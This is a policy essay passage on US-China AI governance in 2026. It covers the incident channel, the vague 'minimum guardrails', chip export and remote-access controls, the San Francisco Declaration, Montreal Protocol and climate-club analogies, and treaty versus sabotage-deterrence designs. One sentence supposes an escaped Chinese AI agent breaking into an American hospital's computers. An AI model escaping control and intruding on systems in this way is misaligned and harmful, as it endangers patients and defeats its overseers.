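Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start the first AI talks between their governments under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed a more pragmatic approach, while *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from DigiChina's American-based editors, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

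After a three-day summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They scheduled talks on AI for November but had not yet agreed on a shared rule. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said China's one-page statement gave few details. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

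The "minimum guardrails" from Shenzhen on 19 November have even less substance. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it positive to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), which relied on Reuters. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but Trump is quoted as saying only that they would be good. On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

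US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). President Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The joint text that Trump and Xi issued with Putin in Shenzhen has four points, on the UN, energy, international courts and nuclear risks, and does not mention AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)).

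| Step | Where it appears | What another country could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | Separate written statements by both governments | Whether it exists, but probably not who uses it or how |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Trump's interview with NBC | Nothing, until somebody defines them |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent's interview with CNBC | Almost nothing, because the software is inside secret command systems |

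The incident channel is worth having because, if an escaped Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, Chinese officials could use it to explain that the break-in was not an attack. But it would help only if officials on both sides were willing to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if both countries used the channel, it would not limit what either of them builds.

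### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence for any chip above a set performance level, and the government usually refuses. The rule also covers many chips made abroad, because they use American designs, software or tools. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of some of the machines used to make the chips.

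Chip designers can work around a fixed threshold, just as AI developers can. Under the October 2023 export rule, officials multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It scores about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models.

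Renting was a larger gap, because a Chinese company could use 10,000 chips in Malaysia over the internet and perform the same 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days as it could with those chips in Shanghai. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government had announced the restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

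The rule will work only if data centres know who their customers are. A Chinese company might rent through a subsidiary in another country or spread its work among many small providers. If officials can make data centres identify their large customers, they will have a system that a safety agreement also needs. Officials currently ask who is renting the chips, and under an agreement they would also have to ask what the customer is training.

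### The San Francisco Declaration

The supply-chain pact is a declaration that members of Pax Silica signed in San Francisco on 15 November. Ten governments almost certainly signed it. The US State Department's announcement, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes at length, names ten, and Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the same ten beneath an official photograph. Five are Western allies: the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Britain. The others are India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) gives a count of nine, taken from the Financial Times, and 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, also lists nine, leaving out Singapore.

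Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow within days. Some EU governments worried that the American terms were too broad and would restrict Europe's freedom to regulate. On 25 November the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily still counted ten signatories and called the group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

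The signatories agreed on a common way to identify "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". The technologies include software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing equipment that a hostile country could use for military or economic advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications. The signatories want stronger enforcement of national rules that protect both. They also proposed five working groups, on subjects from "pro-innovation" policy to security.

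Guancha notes that the declaration creates no common control list and no binding export limits. Pax Silica had drawn similar criticism before. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

### Whether these tools enforce safety

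A penalty on a country for unsafe AI should end when that country makes its AI safe. But the American chip controls would still deny China the restricted chips even if it capped its training runs, admitted inspectors and published every test result. Similarly, governments could join the San Francisco Declaration's proposed working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key industries, supply chains and security without having to limit any training run.

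American policy has also changed for other reasons. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. He required that the US government receive a quarter of the revenue but did not ask the buyers to test their models.

The tools mainly preserve the allies' lead. That can help safety indirectly by giving the allies time to hold back without falling behind. But the tools can also hurt safety by giving China more reason to build its own chip industry, which would leave the allies with less to withhold.

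China currently cannot earn looser export controls on chips by developing AI carefully. Washington could use the controls to enforce limits by stating the conditions for lifting them. For example, it could license chips for any Chinese data centre that accepted power meters and inspectors, and cancel the licence if the owner broke the agreed limit. China might refuse, suspecting that the inspectors were spies or that the chips contained a hidden off switch. American officials who want the largest possible lead over China would also dislike the offer.

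### How the Montreal Protocol drew countries in

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals began with 24 countries and now includes every UN member. Its members used both a trade penalty and funding to encourage other countries to join.

The treaty's members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside it from 1990, and exports to those countries from 1993. They later added bans on products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that hadn't signed could escape the bans by showing that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

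This put pressure on exporters. South Korea, whose electronics factories used CFCs as cleaning solvents, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it cut its use of CFCs anyway. An AI agreement would need some similar way to include Taiwan and its chipmakers.

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the alternatives. In 1990 members created a fund with $160 million for its first three years, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to make most of their cuts.

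Members of the Montreal Protocol had planned to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. In 1993 they decided that a ban was not feasible, partly because customs officers could not identify these goods. A ban on products that an uncontrolled AI model had helped to design would fail for the same reason.

Another advantage of the ozone treaty was that companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals at a tolerable price. Some of the largest producers, such as DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. A government that gives up a more capable AI model has no substitute for it.

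### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how large a trade penalty would have to be to get countries to join a climate agreement. Cutting emissions is another prisoner's dilemma, because each country would rather leave the cost to the others. In his model, club members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country joins if the tariff would cost it more than cutting emissions.

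Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club with an ambitious carbon price held together. At a price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50, a tariff of about 5% achieved most of the possible benefit. At $100, even 10% was not enough for full participation. A club that demands more of its members therefore has to withhold more from outsiders, much as Downs and his colleagues argued about treaties in general.

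The figures are much less encouraging for AI. The Western allies buy more than $1 trillion of Chinese goods a year, so a 5% tariff would come to more than $50 billion, and importers would pay part of it. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion this year, which suggests that leadership in AI is worth far more than the tariff would cost China. American tariffs on Chinese goods have also averaged well above 5% for years. China would hardly notice the threat of another 5%, though it might notice an offer to remove existing tariffs.

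Nordhaus also left retaliation out of his calculations. China responded to the American tariffs of 2025 with controls on rare earths, which reduced supplies to the United States and other countries. In September 2026 the White House was still working to restore normal shipments, according to ABC News.

### What an AI club could withhold

A company can block a country from its website or programming interface, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed how quickly it can do so. But China would lose little from a new block, because OpenAI blocked its programming interface there in 2024, Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies worldwide since September 2025, and China's own censors block ChatGPT. The allies could offer access as a reward, though the Chinese government may not want its companies to rely on a service that the US government can cut off.

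The allies cannot offer open-weight models as a benefit of membership, since anyone can copy them, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. If the allies made their own models expensive or hard to obtain, other countries could turn to China, which is in effect building its own club with easier conditions. In Shanghai in July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones (Asia Times (2026)).

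Chips are the best thing to withhold because they are physical and scarce, and only one customer can use a chip at a time. The allies and Taiwan control most of the supply, at least for now.

A chip club would work better on other outsiders than on China. Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil cannot make advanced chips and would lose a lot of investment without them. If the allies sold chips only to countries that registered them, identified large customers and admitted inspectors, most governments that wanted big data centres would probably accept those terms. Poorer countries might want support similar to the ozone fund, perhaps including time on shared computers and help with testing models. Bringing these countries in would close off many places where a company could hide a training run, even if China never joined.

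### Three designs that deal with China

| Design | Who sets the limit | What happens to a country that exceeds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies first, China later | The allies and their partners | Members face agreed penalties; outsiders lose chips and trade | China may stay outside |
| A US-China agreement that others join | Mainly Washington and Beijing | "Protective actions", from sanctions to military force | Neither government has asked for it |
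| Deterrence by sabotage | Nobody; each rival decides for itself | Rivals hack or attack the project | A misjudgement could start a war |

Amodei prefers to start with the allies, who already share intelligence and most of the supply chain and could test the rules on one another. No agreed text exists, so they would still have to write the enforcement clause. They could suspend chip deliveries to any country that passed the cap, member or not, and let members exceed the cap for as long as an outsider did. The middle-power plans start similarly but also leave out the United States.

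Beijing might see the agreement as a cartel. China has joined agreements that other countries founded, but slowly. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. If China expected to join an AI agreement eventually, it would want a say in the rules before the allies settled them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries could join. Aaron Scher wrote it with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Members would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that could lead to superintelligence. They would also declare and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. A cluster of that size would need about five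 years to reach the training cap, so Scher and his colleagues evidently want a wide margin for better algorithms and for clusters that work together.

The draft's enforcement clause would let members take "protective actions" against anyone who seemed to be building superintelligence, including a country that had never joined. These could range from trade restrictions to cyber operations and, as a last resort, military attacks on the computers. Members would have to explain any action publicly and limit its harm.

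The draft binds both superpowers from the start, so it answers the objection about China more fully than a plan that begins with the allies. The authors concede that the political will does not exist yet. A treaty also cannot bind a country that has not joined it, and the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The clause allowing force would be believable against a small country with one large data centre, but it is much harder to believe that anyone would bomb a data centre in China or the United States. The smaller allies would also have to accept a limit that Washington and Beijing had negotiated without them.

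In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how the threat of sabotage could deter countries from racing to superintelligence without a treaty. They argue that no great power would risk being dominated by a rival that reached superintelligence first, so each would sabotage any rival project that came close. Expecting this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the conditions for it already exist.

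A government that wanted to stop a rival's project would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as having an insider spoil a training run. It could then hack the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. To make such escalation less dangerous, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to build large data centres away from cities, tell one another in advance how they would escalate, and in time allow some inspection.

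Unlike an agreement, sabotage needs nobody's signature, but it often causes only a short delay. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. The computer worm Stuxnet ruined about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places, so destroying one data centre might delay it by only months.

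In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments may not be able to tell when a rival is close to superintelligence, because a new algorithm has no heat signature to detect. They could miss the decisive project or attack a harmless one. If intelligence agencies watch 20 large projects a year and each has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 64%.

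An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would also be an attack on a country with nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, raised the risk of escalation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and doubted that sabotage would work reliably against dispersed or well-protected facilities. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear red lines. That is true of nuclear deterrence, where the forbidden act is an attack that everyone would notice. But with AI, a government would have to judge from incomplete evidence whether a rival had reached a forbidden stage of research, and then decide, perhaps within days, whether to strike. The incident channel would at least let Washington and Beijing question each other before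 acting.
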